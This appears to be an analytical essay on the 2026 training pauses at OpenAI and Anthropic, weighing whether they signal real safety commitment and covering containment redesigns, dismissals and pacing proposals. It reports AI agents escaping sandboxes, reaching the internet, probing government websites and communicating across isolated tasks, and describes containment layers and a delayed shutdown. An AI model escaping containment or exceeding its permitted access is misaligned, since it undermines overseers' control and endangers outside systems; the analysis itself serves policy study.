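| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for developers | Up to 11 days; one abandoned training run |

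In its August post, OpenAI didn't say when the two-week pause began. According to Axios, Altman had already said in late July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, so much of the pause may have been over when the public heard about it. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI also stopped research runs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. Outsiders couldn't see that order, so a company that only wanted to look careful would have had little reason to choose it.

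The August post mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing power for investigating the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The 20% monitoring overhead is likely to matter more because it continues. If OpenAI spent $1 billion a year (an invented figure) running the models it monitors, the monitors would add $200 million a year.

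The length of the second pause is less certain than the dates suggest. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the wider decision on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If that is right, the wider pause lasted about six days.

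OpenAI did not resume the run in which the agent had reached the internet. It planned to start a new one with more alignment training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and so lost whatever computing power the old run had used. *Beijing Business Today* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the developer service were unaffected. Customers therefore noticed nothing during the pause, and any loss would have come later, if a model was delayed.

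Counted in full, OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, slightly less than the shortest gap between its numbered releases in the winter of 2025–26. Outsiders don't know what launch date OpenAI had planned for Astra before August 7, so they can't tell how long the release was delayed or how many days of sales OpenAI gave up.

### Hidden measures that followed

OpenAI rebuilt its training environment for frontier models so that the models have no live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November safety document, describes three layers. A sandbox limits what each model can do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster blocks traffic to the internet. The layers are meant to be independent, so that a model that gets through one is still contained by the others.

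OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that these agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The findings show that the testing was serious and that the first version of the new defenses had weaknesses.

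In the September incident, staff also took about five times as long to stop the run as OpenAI's procedure allowed. Under that procedure, announced in August, staff had 30 minutes after an alert to establish that it was false, and otherwise were supposed to pause the work. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

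*Control Room* describes OpenAI's answer, a central system that every research job running a model must go through. It can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The stop takes effect on the servers that produce the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The delay occurs because the servers store permissions for a short time before checking them again. If the system fails, the models stop too, which is inconvenient for researchers but safer than letting the models run unchecked.

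However, the 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop a job. In June, OpenAI's staff correctly traced an alert to agents using a message board but let the evaluation continue, and a faster switch wouldn't have changed that decision. The faster switch fixes September's mechanical failure, while only the rule about pausing after 30 minutes addresses hesitation by staff.

OpenAI also began to require written safety arguments before frontier training continues. In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September, because nobody can yet argue for an AI model's safety as rigorously as for a reactor's. The September run already had a written safety argument, based on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet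 and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. The argument therefore didn't prevent the escape, but OpenAI learned from it which part of its reasoning to repair.

The changes in August followed a breach that made news worldwide, as one would expect if companies neglect hidden work until an accident reveals the gap. The events of September are harder to explain that way, because OpenAI's own monitor found the escape, nobody outside the company seems to have noticed it, and OpenAI published it within five days. But that same day OpenAI was also answering questions about government websites, and a Senate investigation of the earlier breach was under way, so the company had reason to expect that others would eventually find out about its incidents.

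### Anthropic's argument for carrying on

On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it did not need a pause for its most capable models if staff followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* presents this as a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

The argument is reasonable in principle. A pause protects people only while it lasts, unless staff use the time to build safeguards, so a lab that already has good containment and monitoring gains little by stopping. OpenAI had just found that its monitoring didn't cover all its training runs, so it had more to fix. The argument depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough. METR later agreed in its review that the risk was low, but attributed this more to the models' limits than to the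 safeguards.

Anthropic acted more cautiously than its argument suggested. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after the July incidents, the company stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks to give itself time to install live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Some of the training environments were still waiting for review in September. The pause was narrower than the one Anthropic had argued against, so its actions didn't strictly contradict its argument. But readers of the August report could easily have concluded that Anthropic had seen no need to stop anything.

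Anthropic's behavior fits real concern better than an attempt to win credit for caution. It did not announce its pause in July or August, which let OpenAI look like the careful company for two weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic began moving product engineers to security in April, three months before it disclosed the incidents. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting set security criteria. Moving the engineers may also partly reflect the commercial need to protect a model as valuable as Mythos.

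### Would a careless lab have done the same?

By Spence's test, a pause is informative only if a lab with less concern for safety would have found it a worse bargain.

Anthropic's decision in April does fairly well on this test. No law required it, no breach had embarrassed the company, and a rival launched while it waited. The lost sales grew each week, making them what CSET calls an installment cost. Anthropic recovered some of that cost through publicity, goodwill in Washington and relationships with Glasswing's partners. A lab with little concern for safety might have valued those benefits too, but it would probably have taken them and still launched in April or May.

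The August pause is weaker evidence, partly because OpenAI's framework already committed it to halt development when a model reached the Critical level. The pause is still some evidence, especially since OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached that level, whereas in February it had treated doubt about its models' autonomy as a reason to go without safeguards. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, and even a careless company might have paused for two weeks after a breach that had drawn the attention of prosecutors and lawmakers.

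Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars. Investors pay for growth, so releasing a model late does more financial damage just before an offering. They also dislike lawsuits and uncontrolled agents, so a pause that reassures them could make up for the losses it causes. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. A share offering therefore makes short, well-publicized pauses weaker evidence of a commitment to safety. A pause of several months would be stronger evidence, because the company would lose its place among the leading models.

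The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep staff. By August, the company had lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, as well as Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety or alignment work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. He also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. If he is right about the departures, OpenAI kept people who are hard to replace, and the pause may reflect what its researchers would tolerate more than what its leaders wanted. Employees can see work that is hidden from customers, and their concern can still change what a company does.

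Outsiders also had to take the companies' word that training had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

### Three dismissals in October

How useful internal safety work is to outsiders depends on whether people can tell them about it. Around the end of the September pause, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI commented publicly a week later.

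The company said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no more specific explanation.

The researchers described the events differently in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job and he got no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired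 the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues more afraid to disagree openly, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

Both accounts could be largely true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company whose models had just broken into another firm has good reason to protect details of its security. It is in the researchers' interest to defend their conduct and in OpenAI's not to describe it. Choosing between the accounts would require the messages to METR, the terms METR was working under, and examples of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who didn't work on safety.

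Korbak and Balesni both worked on ways for outsiders to learn about safety measures they can't see. Regardless of who is right, the dismissals could make their former colleagues more careful about what they tell evaluators. Outside reviews would then become less informative, even if OpenAI's safeguards improved. Fear of leaks to competitors or a serious breach of the rules would explain the dismissals better than a concern only for appearances, since firing safety researchers days after a safety pause was bound to look bad.

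### What lab employees say one company can do

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately slowing progress, but didn't ask any company to slow down now.

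More than 1,200 people signed the statement, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count by company, based on LinkedIn staff numbers: 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. xAI was notably missing. The signers are a small minority, but they include many of the people who decide how models get built.

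Statements from AI company employees are useful evidence about release competition because the employees experience the pressure and their companies would rather not admit to cutting corners. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition, left to itself, favors whoever goes fastest and takes the biggest risks. His colleague Micah Carroll worried that efforts to reduce the risks would not keep up with new models arriving every couple of weeks. Neither identified a particular safeguard that a launch had displaced.

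Axios compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If that is right, the labs would need someone to enforce an agreement not to race. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race at intermediate levels of danger depends on what they expect each other to do, so reliable information about what the others are doing might be enough to prevent a race.

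Within three weeks of the statement, OpenAI had announced a pause, and Anthropic had one under way that the public didn't know about. So a lab can evidently stop some of its work alone for a few weeks. The insiders' claim is more plausible for longer pauses, since a few weeks set a lab back about one release cycle and a year would set it back many. The summer's pauses are also a poor test of what happens to a lab that slows down alone, because each lab's closest rival had slowed down too.

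The main reason to discount the statement is that signing it commits nobody to anything, and the action it proposes would have to come from a government whose president said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes". A lab that never meant to slow down could endorse it as easily as one that did. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which makes it less of a protest by employees than the signatures suggest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected that the text understates the danger. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and brought in people who disagree about how large the danger is.

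But Amodei's call to slow development, which Altman backed, has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, TechSpot reports. Felstead had hoped the law would avoid this problem. Critics can also quote such public statements when a company rushes its next launch.

### The proposal for agreed limits

On September 3, five state lawmakers who had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California asked the labs to go beyond a request to Washington. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the labs to immediately set up a framework for pacing, which the companies would negotiate together and independent parties could verify. The lawmakers wanted the companies to act first because they expected the technology to move faster than governments.

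OpenAI first replied in an October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, where it supported combining collective action by labs with government measures and promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon". On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

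According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, OpenAI wrote that its pauses had hurt it competitively and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. It wants the first shared check to measure how well people can monitor a model. Every lab would then have to do this safety work, which is hard to see from outside, and none could save time by neglecting it. But OpenAI didn't specify where the first limit should be or what a lab would have to show to pass it. Until other labs accept such details, supporting the proposal commits a lab to little more than signing the July statement did.

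OpenAI suggested perplexity as one measure of when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, as the number of equally likely choices it is effectively guessing among. A model that always gave the correct next token a 10% chance would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave it 20% would have a perplexity of 5. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and works for models of any size. OpenAI also published how its own scores had changed over time.

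Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at acting in the world without improving its prediction of text. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests the same, because limiting the one thing outsiders can measure encourages labs to put their effort into what the limit doesn't cover. The AI agents that escaped over the summer ran on models trained with reinforcement learning.
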